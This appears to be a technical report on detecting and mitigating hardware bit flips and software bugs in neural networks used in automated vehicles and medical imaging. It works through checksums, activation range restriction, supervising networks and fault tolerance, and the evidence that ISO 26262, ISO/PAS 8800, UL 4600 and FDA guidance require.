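The column sums of A are [4 6], and multiplying this by B gives [62 72]. These must equal the column sums of the product, and they do (19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72). Similarly, the row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product.

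Now suppose a flipped bit turns the 22 into 54. The second column adds up to 104 instead of 72, and the first row to 73 instead of 41. The error must be where that row and column meet, and both sums are 32 too high, so subtracting 32 restores the 22.

For two n × n matrices, the checks add 2n² multiplications to the original n³, an overhead of 2 ÷ n. That is 100% for the 2 × 2 matrices in this example but 0.2% for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. The correction step takes more computation, but as Xue and colleagues point out, the system only needs it after detecting an error.

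A checksum can miss a corrupted weight. If the 6 in B becomes a 7 before the multiplication, the product is [19 23; 43 53], and the column check passes because it uses the same wrong weight. The row check detects the error only if the system calculated and stored the row sums, 11 and 15, before the weight changed. A flipped bit in the stored sums would cause a false alarm.

The check must also allow for small rounding differences, so it misses errors smaller than that allowance. It doesn't cover steps such as rectification and max-pooling.

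### Range restriction

Enormous values cause most of the serious damage from flipped bits, and a network can remove them without knowing where they came from. The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many normal images and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
2. Store these values as the layer's bounds.
3. In use, compare each activation with the bounds of its layer.
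4. Replace any activation outside the bounds, and raise an alarm if the system needs one.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) ran the most detailed test of this method as part of a safety argument in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used three image classifiers, all from 2015 or earlier, with FP32 numbers. They set the bounds using 143,000 ImageNet training photographs and tested on 1,000 others. The lower bound was always 0, and the upper bound varied by layer, from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and 65 to 170 in AlexNet.

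The first experiment measured how well the bounds detect errors, without replacing any values. It flipped one random bit per image, anywhere in the 32 bits of a weight or activation. Precision is the share of alarms where the label was wrong, excluding runs that produced infinity or NaN. Recall is the share of wrong labels that came with an alarm.

| Network and location of the flip | Silent corruption | Infinity or NaN | Precision | Recall |
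|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weight | 1.8% | 0.03% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50, activation | 1.3% | 0.05% | 98.0% | 100% |
| VGG-16, weight | 2.4% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16, activation | 1.6% | 0.6% | 82.0% | 100% |
| AlexNet, weight | 2.2% | 0.3% | 100% | 98.9% |
| AlexNet, activation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 91.3% | 99.4% |

The 1.8% for ResNet-50 is already an average over all 32 bit positions, so the earlier FIT estimates for its weights that scaled this figure down by 9 ÷ 32 are too low. Without that scaling, the correct estimates range from 15 FIT at the assumed raw rate to 302 FIT at the highest sourced rate. The fleet of 3,000 cars would then have between 0.4 and 8 harmful corruptions a year, not 0.1 to 2.2.

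Geissler and colleagues then compared ways of replacing the out-of-range values. Ranger, an earlier method, sets them to the nearest bound, and Clipper sets them to 0. Backflip estimates the original value from the size of the faulty one. A value more than 2⁶⁴ times the upper bound must come from a flip in the top exponent bit of a number below 2, so Backflip substitutes 0. It substitutes 2 for values between twice the bound and that limit, and the upper bound for values only slightly too large. Two other methods rescale the affected part of the layer or fill it in from undamaged parts.

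This comparison used only flips in the sign and exponent bits, which made silent corruption about four times as common as in the table. With ten flips at once and no protection, at least 50% of images got a wrong label after weight flips and at least 32% after activation flips. Clipper and Backflip reduced silent corruption to about 1% or less for weight flips and under 0.5% for activation flips.

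Ranger did much worse against weight flips, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A corrupted weight can push a large part of a layer out of range. Ranger sets all those activations to the maximum, which leaves a strong false signal, while Clipper removes the signal by setting them to 0. Clipper is also one of the methods that need the least computation, since it only compares values and replaces those out of range.

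Range restriction was less effective against infinity and NaN. With ten weight flips, runs with these outputs fell from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50 but stayed at 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet. NaN is neither above nor below any bound, so a simple comparison does not catch it. A system needs a separate test for NaN, which is easy to add.

### From detection rates to a safety argument

Only some wrong labels are dangerous. Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic camera images and counted a mistake as critical if the network labelled a road user as something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian as a car or as empty background. Without protection, about 41% of the wrong labels caused by bit flips in weights were critical. The share was 78% for bit flips in activations, because these often made the network report background. The most common critical mistake from weight flips was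 labelling a pedestrian as a car, and Clipper and Backflip prevented over 99% of these mistakes.

The safety argument combines these results in two formulas:

probability of loss = probability of failure × [(1 − probability of detection) + (1 − probability of mitigation)]

risk = sum over all fault types of (probability of loss × severity)

Here "failure" means that the soft error occurs. With 99.7% detection and 99% mitigation, the bracketed term is 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013, so 1.3% of the faults would lead to a loss. Severity is 1 for a critical mistake and 0 for any other.

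The first formula is an approximation that works only when the probabilities of detection and mitigation are both high. If both were zero, the bracket would be 2, and losses would be twice as common as faults. If mitigation depends on detection, the exact bracket is 1 − (detection × mitigation). At 99% for each, this gives 0.0199, close to the approximation's 0.02.

Geissler and colleagues treat the probability of failure as given, because clipping an activation doesn't change how often particles hit the chip. Their argument is therefore incomplete without a FIT rate. They also assume that infinity and NaN values don't affect safety, because the system can rerun the network, use a backup or stop the vehicle. They did not build or test any of these responses.

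### Errors that stay in range

Range restriction can't detect an error that stays within the bounds. In a layer with an upper bound of 45, one flipped exponent bit can turn an activation of 2.5 into 40, and another can turn 30 into almost 0. In the three classifiers, weight flips that left every activation in range changed the label in at most 0.02% of cases. A detector that only just recognises a distant pedestrian might be more sensitive, because a small change could push the pedestrian's score below the threshold.

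Bounds catch fewer errors when values are stored in the INT8 number format, because a flipped bit can't make a stored value enormous and most errors stay in range.

The bounds also depend on the images used to set them. Fog or low sun might produce activations that the training images never produced, and clipping these would damage a correct result. Ma and Bloom add that networks that output a quantity, such as a distance, rely on the exact size of their activations, so clipping suits them less well than it suits classifiers.

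### Training networks to tolerate faults

Fault-aware training simulates faults while the network learns, so that it relies less on any single part. Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, tested this on small image classifiers with weights and activations of one to four bits. They held one channel (the output of one filter) at a fixed value, as a permanent fault might. In one network, the worst such fault reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 50.8%. After fault-aware training, worst-case accuracy was 82.4%, with no loss of accuracy on fault-free hardware.

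Fault-aware training can also reduce the redundancy a network needs. To keep the worst-case error of another network below 13.84%, designers would have to triplicate 278 channels after normal training but only 2 after fault-aware training.

Faults simulated during training should resemble the real ones. Dropout2D, a standard technique that switches off random channels during training, worked about as well against a stuck channel as training with that fault. It was clearly worse than training with the simulated fault when the fault affected the same pixel in every channel. A different chip may have different faults, so a manufacturer that moves its network to one may have to retrain it.

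Ma and Bloom combined fault-aware training with repair while the network runs. Their training makes each row of weights follow a smooth pattern that a few dozen numbers can describe. A corrupted weight stands out from the pattern, and the program replaces it with an estimate based on the other weights. This multiplied the time between reloads by 2.04 when the limit was 5% extra error and by 1.96 when it was 50%, while SECDED helped much less at the higher limit. The networks were small and the strikes simulated, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large vision network.

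### Protecting the most vulnerable parts

Faults in a few bits and layers cause most of the damage, so designers can concentrate protection there. In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a program by trial and error to choose which bits to protect in each layer. They report an improvement of at least 10% to 15% over both an ordinary error-correcting code and protecting only the top bits. Their tests used a simple network and ResNet-18 on small standard images.

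Software for devices with two different accelerators normally divides a neural network's layers between them to save time and energy. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) added a third goal, reducing the expected loss of accuracy from faults. This moved one or two sensitive layers in each of five networks to the other accelerator. Accuracy under faults rose by 9.81 percentage points on average, while delay increased by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%.

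That gain requires an extreme fault rate, with a 10% chance of corruption for each weight or activation. In ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights, this could mean more than a million wrong weights. When the chance was 1%, the gain was only 0.48 to 1.26 points, and even that fault rate is far higher than natural radiation would cause. The method is better suited to chips that run at very low voltage, where errors are more common.

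### A second network that watches the first

An image network gives every class a score, and the pattern of scores can help reveal errors. A network that recognises a handwritten 5 usually also gives fairly high scores to 3, 8 and 9. If the top score is for 7 but the others look like those of a typical 5, something has probably gone wrong. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, trained small supervising networks to recognise such mismatches. A supervising network takes only the scores as input, so the original network needs no changes, and the supervisor adds only 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters.

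They tested it with single flipped bits in the weights and biases of five image classifiers. The last column below is calculated for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second:

| Supervised network | Wrong labels detected | False alarms on correct labels | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 3.8% | 45 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 95.4% | 2.6% | 31 |
| MobileNetV3 | 91.5% | 12.0% | 144 |
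| ShuffleNetV2 | 93.7% | 7.2% | 86 |
| MNASNet | 94.2% | 7.6% | 91 |

Unlike range restriction, this method can detect errors that stay in range, if they disturb the pattern of scores. But it misses 5% to 9% of wrong labels, and in a car it would raise a false alarm every second or two.

Cano-Páez and colleagues also compare their method with error-correcting codes. The comparison is misleading because an error-correcting code restores the right answer, while a supervising network only signals that the answer may be wrong. In their figures, the accuracy of ResNet-50 with supervision rises from about 82% to nearly 100% when one bit in a million is wrong. Flipped bits would not improve its labels that much, so this accuracy must be the share of results that the supervising network judged correctly, not the share of correct labels.

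### Software bugs

None of these methods would have corrected the design of Uber's software, which worked as its developers had written it. Bugs in open-source driving software can take many forms. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms. The root causes include flawed algorithms, missing or wrong conditions, numerical mistakes, misuse of memory and incorrect settings. The symptoms range from a program that won't start to a car that turns badly or handles obstacles incorrectly. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 1,331 fixes in the same two systems. Fixes to path planning, the flow of data and settings were among the most common.

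Three-quarters of these fixes come from Autoware, and Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file, so the more complicated bugs may be missing. Even failures that are fixed in one file can involve several components, as they often did in a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems cited in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026).

Many bugs have nothing to do with the neural network. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, 31% concerned the interface with different car models and 26% concerned planning and control. Such bugs can still cause crashes. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes 34 bugs found in simulation tests of Autoware and two other programs, and a collision helped to reveal 76% of them.

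Comparing two copies of the same program doesn't reveal its bugs, because both copies share them. Bugs that depend on timing are a partial exception, since two copies may not run at exactly the same pace.

### Different designs and independent monitors

One remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams solve the same problem in different ways. For neural networks, this could mean using two networks with different structures and training data. Comparing their outputs would reveal some mistakes that hardware checks could not detect.

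The benefit of using two networks depends on how often both fail on the same input, which can't be calculated from their separate accuracies. In Cano-Páez and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 misclassified 19.1% of ImageNet images and EfficientNetV2-S misclassified 15.8%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.0% of images (0.191 × 0.158). If ResNet-50 misclassified every image that EfficientNetV2-S did, both would be wrong on 15.8%. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 15.8%, and measuring it requires testing both networks on the same images.

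Two networks are likely to miss more of the same pedestrians than they would if their errors were independent. A person in a dark coat at dusk is hard to detect for any network that relies on camera images, and two networks trained on the same images lack the same examples. Suppose each network misses 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in 1 case out of 10,000, but if half of each network's misses are shared, this happens in 1 case out of 200. Developers should therefore measure joint misses on difficult scenes, because tests on easy images exaggerate the benefit of using both networks.

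A different type of sensor usually adds more independence than a second camera network. Radar doesn't depend on light, so darkness won't cause it to fail along with the camera, although heavy rain may affect both to some degree. Volvo's emergency braking was independent of Uber's software in this way, but Uber had switched it off.

A monitor can also be much simpler than the system it checks. It might test whether the planned path crosses an obstacle, whether the car can stop within the distance it can see, or whether a pedestrian has vanished from the list of detected objects between two frames. A monitor with a few hundred lines of code is easier to test thoroughly than a whole driving system. But if it gets its obstacle data from the same network as the driving system, it can't detect a pedestrian that the network never reported.

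Simple checks can help hospitals in the same way. A program could compare the pixel spacing in a scan with the scanner's settings, which would reveal the flipped bit that turns a 10 mm growth into a 14 mm one. It could also compare a tumour outline with the one from an earlier scan. A large shift might be real, but it would give the oncologist a reason to check the outline.

### What to do after an alarm

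Detecting an error achieves little unless the system has a suitable response. Running the network again is the quickest, but it works only for some causes:

| Cause of the error | Run again | Reload the weights, then run again | Use a second chip with the same software | Use a different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in an activation | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Fails | Works | Works if it has its own copy | Works |
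| Permanent chip defect | Usually fails | Usually fails | Works | Works if on another chip |
| Software bug or poor training | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails | May work |

A system can try these responses in order, as long as it has time. Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the parameters and repeating the inference. At 120 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres during a repeat that takes 50 milliseconds, which is usually acceptable. It would travel 333 metres during a 10-second computer restart, so a backup has to be running already.

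If the error persists, the car has to stop, and stopping safely also requires working equipment. Braking gently from 120 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 17 seconds and nearly 280 metres, during which the car must still stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles. A backup that only applies the brakes could leave the car standing in a motorway lane. One that also steers could bring the car to the shoulder, but it would be more complex and so more likely to have bugs. The car could also hand control to a human driver, if that person is paying attention.

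Handling a detected fault is usually easier in medical software than in automated driving, because the software can withhold the result. A triage tool should tell the radiologist when its analysis has failed, because a scan left unflagged looks the same as one in which the tool found no bleed. The hospital should also have a rule for such scans, such as reading them as soon as possible. During an operation, a navigation system can't withhold its display so easily, because the surgeon may already be relying on it. It would need to give a clear warning and let the surgeon check the instrument's position in another way.

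### False alarms and availability

Real hardware errors are so rare that even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives a false alarm on one frame in a million. At 20 frames a second, that is one false alarm about every 14 hours of driving. If harmful bit flips occur at 15 FIT (15 per billion hours), the car will have one about every 67 million hours, so about one alarm in five million would be genuine.

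Whether a false alarm every 14 hours is acceptable depends on how the system responds. Repeating one frame that often adds almost no overhead, but making an emergency stop that often could easily cause more crashes than the bit flips would. The supervising network's 45 false alarms a minute with ResNet-50 might be tolerable if each one only triggers a repeat, but a car could not stop for each of them.

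Small tests can't show that a detector's false alarms are rare enough for it to trigger a drastic response such as braking. Geissler and colleagues saw no out-of-range activations when they ran their test images without faults. But even with no false alarms in 1,000 images, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or one every 17 seconds at 20 frames a second. A developer who wants to link the alarm to the brakes would need to test it on many millions of frames from varied roads and weather.

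Designers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it then misses more errors. Raising an upper bound from 45 to 90, for example, would let through a bit flip that turns an activation of 5 into 80. Designers can also require an alarm in three consecutive frames before the car reacts. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car travels 1.4 metres while waiting for the two extra frames. The wait removes isolated false alarms but not those caused by an unusual scene, which may last for many frames. Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking had the same purpose, but the car travelled much farther during it.

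A hospital can tolerate more false alarms, but only if it repeats the analysis before withholding a result. With 200 scans a day and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, the software would flag about eight correct results as possibly faulty. Repeating those analyses at 30 seconds each would take about four minutes of computing a day. Withholding the results instead would leave about eight patients a day without the software's triage.

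## What safety standards and regulators require as evidence

Engineers who add error-correcting memory, checksums or a backup computer must still show that these protections are enough. For cars, the main functional safety standard is ISO 26262, which sets numerical targets for hardware faults. The medical standards set no comparable targets. None of these standards specifically requires developers to measure how often a flipped bit makes a neural network miss a pedestrian or a tumour.

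### The three hardware targets in ISO 26262

A manufacturer first rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how well those involved could avoid harm. The ratings run from Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A to ASIL D, the strictest. A driverless car's failure to brake for a pedestrian would probably be rated ASIL D. The manufacturer then writes a safety goal, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path", and adds up the hardware faults that could violate it.

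The calculation depends on what protects the car from each fault. A single-point fault violates the safety goal directly, because nothing checks for it. A residual fault is missed by a check that catches most faults of its type. A latent fault is an undetected fault in the check itself, and it does harm only when another fault occurs.

If λ is a failure rate in FIT, the single-point fault metric (SPFM), as defined in *ACCESS* (2024), is

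SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) ÷ Σλ

where the sums cover all the safety-related hardware. The latent fault metric (LFM) looks at the remaining faults and gives the share that do not stay hidden:

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent ÷ Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

For ASIL D, the single-point fault metric (SPFM) must be at least 99% and the latent fault metric (LFM) at least 90%. The third measure is the rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal, averaged over the vehicle's life. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (In Compliance, 2016) lists the targets as 10 FIT (failures per billion hours) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B, though the ASIL B target is only recommended.

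Here is a made-up camera computer, on the assumption that any uncaught fault in its first three parts could hide a pedestrian:

| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Protection | Share caught | Faults not caught (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | 1,800 | Error correction | 99.5% | 9 |
| Arithmetic units | 80 | Checksums | 95% | 4 |
| Power supply | 20 | Voltage monitor | 90% | 2 |
| Checking circuits | 100 | Self-test at start-up | 80% | 20 (latent) |

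The first three parts leave 15 FIT of residual faults out of a total of 2,000, so

SPFM = 1 − 15 ÷ 2,000 = 99.25%

LFM = 1 − 20 ÷ (2,000 − 15) = 99.0%

Both percentages meet their targets, but the total of 15 FIT is above the limit of 10. If better error correction catches 99.9% of the memory faults, their contribution falls from 9 FIT to 1.8 and the total falls to 7.8, which is below the limit.

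Over a life of 10,000 hours, the average chance that the checking circuits have a latent fault is about 0.01% (20 × 10⁻⁹ × 10,000 ÷ 2). If such a fault disables every check, latent faults add an average of 0.01% of the roughly 1,900 FIT that the checks would otherwise catch, or 0.19 FIT. The computer's total is then about 8 FIT, so it passes.

### What the percentages can hide

A large, well-protected memory can raise the SPFM even as the number of dangerous faults grows. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, analysed a small data queue with error-correcting memory. When they enlarged it from 16 entries to 1,024, the SPFM rose from 90.60% to 97.17%. But the unprotected control circuit grew too, and by their figures the number of possible faults that could do harm undetected rose from about 1,000 to about 18,400. Neural-network chips contain a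 lot of memory, so the same could happen in them. The limit in FIT guards against this because it caps the absolute rate of dangerous faults.

The metrics also depend on the accuracy of the fault analysis. Grosse and colleagues first estimated the small queue's SPFM at 85.35%. Without changing the circuit, they raised the estimate to 90.60% by working out more precisely which faults could spread and which the decoder would detect.

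A chip can also have a low dangerous failure rate but miss the SPFM target. Texas Instruments (2021) reports a dangerous failure rate of only 3.67 FIT for the TCAN1167-Q1, which connects a car's controllers to its data network, but an SPFM of 80.75%, far below the 99% target for ASIL D. The chip has few faults to begin with (about 19 FIT) and catches a modest share of them. A manufacturer using it for an ASIL D function would need other parts of the system to catch more.

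The limit of 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours) covers every part whose failure could violate the safety goal, including the camera, the wiring and the brakes. Research on neural networks often compares the failure rate of one chip with the whole limit. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes control units with a stated failure rate of, for example, 3 FIT, which would leave 7 FIT for all the other parts.

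The three metrics do not cover software bugs, which have no random failure rate. For these bugs, ISO 26262 relies on reviews, testing and a controlled development process. The metrics also do not cover a network that is not good enough at its task. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

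### What the other vehicle standards add

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, addresses conditions that make a working system behave dangerously. A developer looks for these conditions and then improves the system or restricts its use. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) found the early version of little help for driverless cars because it gave guidance only up to partial automation. The full standard, published in 2022, applies to all levels from driver assistance to full automation.

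ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the group and the only ISO document here written specifically for AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes "random hardware errors of AI elements", but according to its introduction, it handles malfunctions by tailoring or extending ISO 26262, and its own approach to safety analysis is "focused on insufficiencies".

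*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects traffic signs. One of the requirements it lists is that a developer must fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults pose no unreasonable risk. The example then assumes that these faults are "addressed elsewhere".

One of Hawkins's requirements, that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, would be useful for judging hardware faults. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car receives about 115 frames over that distance, so the network may miss the sign in about six. A flipped activation that spoils one frame would account for one of those misses, whereas a corrupted weight could make the network miss the sign in all 115. A developer could run the same test with injected faults, although the example does not require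 this.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) combines ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model and ISO 26262 to the non-AI parts. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats, so the developer can place the strictest requirements on the monitor. But Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor has to handle every way the network can fail, or the network must meet some of the safety requirements itself. They injected faults into the sensor readings rather than the network's weights or activations.

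UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product and have an independent assessor check it. The standard lists many problems the safety case should address, including hardware faults, but leaves the developer to choose and justify numerical targets. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but only for functional safety.

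| Document | Hardware fault | Software bug | Network not good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes, with numerical targets | Yes, through the development process | No |
| ISO 21448 | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mostly through ISO 26262 | Through ISO 26262, with additions for AI | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Yes, in the safety case | Yes, in the safety case | Yes, in the safety case |

### Medical devices rely on general risk analysis

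ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards in normal and fault conditions, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, reduce the risk, and check that the measures work. For a tool that flags brain bleeds, the risk analysis might include the entry "memory error causes a missed bleed", with a checksum on the weights as the remedy. But the manufacturer decides how detailed the analysis is, and could cover every kind of bit flip with a single entry for "computer failure".

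IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain medical software. It classifies software by the harm a failure could cause, from class A (no injury) to class C (death or serious injury). Manufacturers must assume when assigning a class that the software will fail, so they cannot lower the class by arguing that bit flips are rare. They must also consider hardware failures as a possible cause of dangerous software behaviour. The standard does not specify a fault-injection test or an acceptable rate of corrupted outputs.

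IEC 60601-1, which applies to medical electrical equipment such as CT scanners, comes closest to a hardware requirement. It requires the equipment to stay safe when any single fault occurs. A flipped bit could count as such a fault, but the standard has no metric for the effect of a flipped bit on a neural network. The standard also generally doesn't apply to software that a hospital installs on its own server. The software company may not know whether that server has error-correcting memory unless it requires such memory as a condition of use.

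In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA asks manufacturers to submit a risk analysis, a description of the software's design and test results, with more detail if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices, which covers training data, performance in different groups of patients, monitoring after release and clear information for users. These topics fit the evidence, since poor performance is a better-documented cause of errors than hardware faults. The draft leaves hardware faults to the general risk analysis.

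Under a third guidance document, final since December 2024, a manufacturer can get approval in advance for planned changes to an AI model. Retraining a network or converting it to a more compact number format can change which bit flips do harm, so a manufacturer that had measured the effect of bit flips would have to repeat the measurement after such a change. The simplest way to ensure this is to include the repeat measurement in the plan.

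### A safety argument in four steps

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a hardware fault will very rarely make a car miss a pedestrian and hit her. The argument needs four numbers:

rate of harm = fault rate × share that corrupts the output × share that goes undetected × share that leads to harm

The example below uses ResNet-50's weights without error correction and assumes 1 FIT per megabit, as in the earlier conversion. Geissler and colleagues measured the second and third values for an image classifier but assumed the fault rate.

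| Step | Value | Result so far | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 819 FIT | 819 FIT | Partial: radiation tests and manufacturers' data for some chips, but no rate of defective chips in cars |
| Share that corrupts the output | 1.8% | 15 FIT | Yes for research networks, little for commercial ones |
| Share that goes undetected | 0.3% | 0.04 FIT | Partial: tests of research methods, mostly on small or old networks |
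| Share that leads to harm | Unknown | At most 0.04 FIT | Simulations only |

The evidence is weakest for the last step, but in this example the result would be far below 10 FIT even if every undetected error caused a death.

Without the detector, the first two steps give 302 FIT at the highest raw rate used earlier. To reach 10 FIT, the developer would have to show that no more than about 3% of the corrupted outputs lead to harm. No public study supports a figure that precise, because the simulations cover only a few roads and driving systems.

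A defective chip is a problem even with the detector. The illustration based on Google's median bad processor gave about 4,500 wrong labels per billion hours. If the detector missed 0.3% of these, about 14 would remain, still above the limit for a car with that chip. The detector would probably miss more than 0.3%, because the 4,500 figure is based on 8-bit networks, where range checks catch fewer errors.

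The example has other weaknesses. It applies a classifier's results to pedestrian detection, and it counts only the weights. It also treats every detected error as harmless, which is true only if the car responds in time. A real safety case would need all four values for the same chip, network and vehicle.

### Is a compliant chip enough?

Some engineers hold that existing hardware standards already cover neural networks. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that a neuron whose connection changes at random in use has a conventional fault in what the network runs on, and that the result, a wrong output, is also familiar. Standard fault analysis therefore applies. (The paper does recommend special tools for faults that only networks have, such as a poor training set.)

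Two arguments support relying on the chip. First, the 3 FIT for the control unit described above includes every kind of fault in the unit, even those that wouldn't violate a safety goal. If that rate is correct, hardware faults in the unit can't make any network miss a pedestrian more than three times per billion hours, because the network may mask some of the faults but can't add to them. Second, the developer can retrain the network as often as necessary without repeating the hardware analysis.

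Critics reply that the chip's figures may not be right for neural networks. The Embedded Computing Design trade article *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* claims that fault injection and calculations of diagnostic coverage (the share of faults that a check catches) "do not translate cleanly" to machine learning. This is only an assertion, but some experimental evidence supports it.

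In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) simulated the circuit of a commercial accelerator and injected over 2 million faults for each of three networks. They assumed the memory had its own protection. In all four versions of the chip, a small image classifier was the least vulnerable and a speech-recognition network the most. The most sensitive parts of the chip also differed between networks, so protection designed around a few networks might be too weak for another.

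Tyagi and colleagues conclude that the unprotected chip misses the ASIL D target with every network, but their numbers are inconsistent. They give the rate of silent corruption as below 10⁻¹⁶ per inference in the introduction, but as at or above that value in the results section. That value is the limit for the smallest version of the chip. The per-inference limits correspond to 1.2 to 2.7 FIT, ten times the FIT limits printed in the paper. The differences between networks are more reliable because they don't depend on the limit.

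The damage from a hardware fault also depends on the pattern of errors it causes. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, corrupted the weights of YOLOP, a network that finds vehicles, lane lines and drivable road. Errors along a whole row of weights did much more damage than isolated ones, and lane line detection degraded most. A single hardware fault can cause a whole row of errors, but it counts as only one fault in the chip metrics. Munir mainly added random noise instead of flipping bits, so the results show which patterns are dangerous but not how often hardware produces them.

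The opposite complaint is that generic metrics require too much protection. Duplicating the whole accelerator would double its area. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that they could meet the ASIL D target with 38% more area by duplicating only the two blocks that direct the flow of data and decode the weights, and using sturdier storage cells in two others.

Default assumptions can also make a chip look worse than it is. For its network chip, Texas Instruments assumes that half of all transient faults in digital logic and memory are harmless unless the customer has better information. If a memory had 100 FIT of bit flips in ResNet-50's weights, this assumption would leave 50 FIT of dangerous faults, while Geissler and colleagues' measurement would leave 1.8 FIT.

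Whether chip-level evidence is enough depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the chip catches nearly all random hardware faults whatever software it runs, and tests support this, chip-level evidence is enough for those faults. If the developer leaves out some protection because the network tolerates most bit flips, the chip's metrics are no longer sufficient. The developer then needs fault-injection results for that network and number format, and new results after retraining.

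Neither approach deals well with manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, because a fleet's average failure rate can meet the target even if a few cars have defective chips. Finding those cars requires checks during use, such as regular self-tests.

### Which documents are binding, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

ISO, IEC and UL standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory. Car manufacturers commonly write ISO 26262 into contracts with their suppliers, so a chip company may have to comply even where no law requires it.

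UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is binding in Japan, the EU member states and other countries that apply it. Its approval tests include feeding the system the signals that a faulty unit would produce. A tester could use these to check how a car reacts when a pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects, but the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to show how often a bit flip would cause that. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to show an approval authority that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules has been working on a global regulation for automated driving based on a safety case. The United States has no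 federal requirement of this kind, despite the NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash.

US law requires FDA clearance or approval for most AI-enabled medical devices. FDA guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in another way. The agency recognises ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and IEC 60601-1, so manufacturers can cite compliance with them in an application. On 2 February 2026, the FDA's binding quality rules for device manufacturers incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. The new rules put more emphasis on risk management throughout a product's life but add no test for hardware faults in neural networks. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires risk management, and manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971 to comply.

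The vehicle standards are changing faster. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, and ISO had already marked it for revision by 10 February 2026. ISO 26262 is getting a third edition, which UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast for 2027, with additions for AI. The parts that matter most for hardware faults are ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11*, the guidelines for semiconductors, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, which contains the hardware metrics. Comments on a working draft of Part 11 closed on 3 March 2026, and the new version of Part 5 is due to go to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

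The published scope of the Part 5 draft is the same as that of the 2018 edition and still excludes nominal performance. The scope doesn't show whether the formulas or targets will change. Until the new edition is published, a manufacturer has to meet the 2018 targets to claim compliance.
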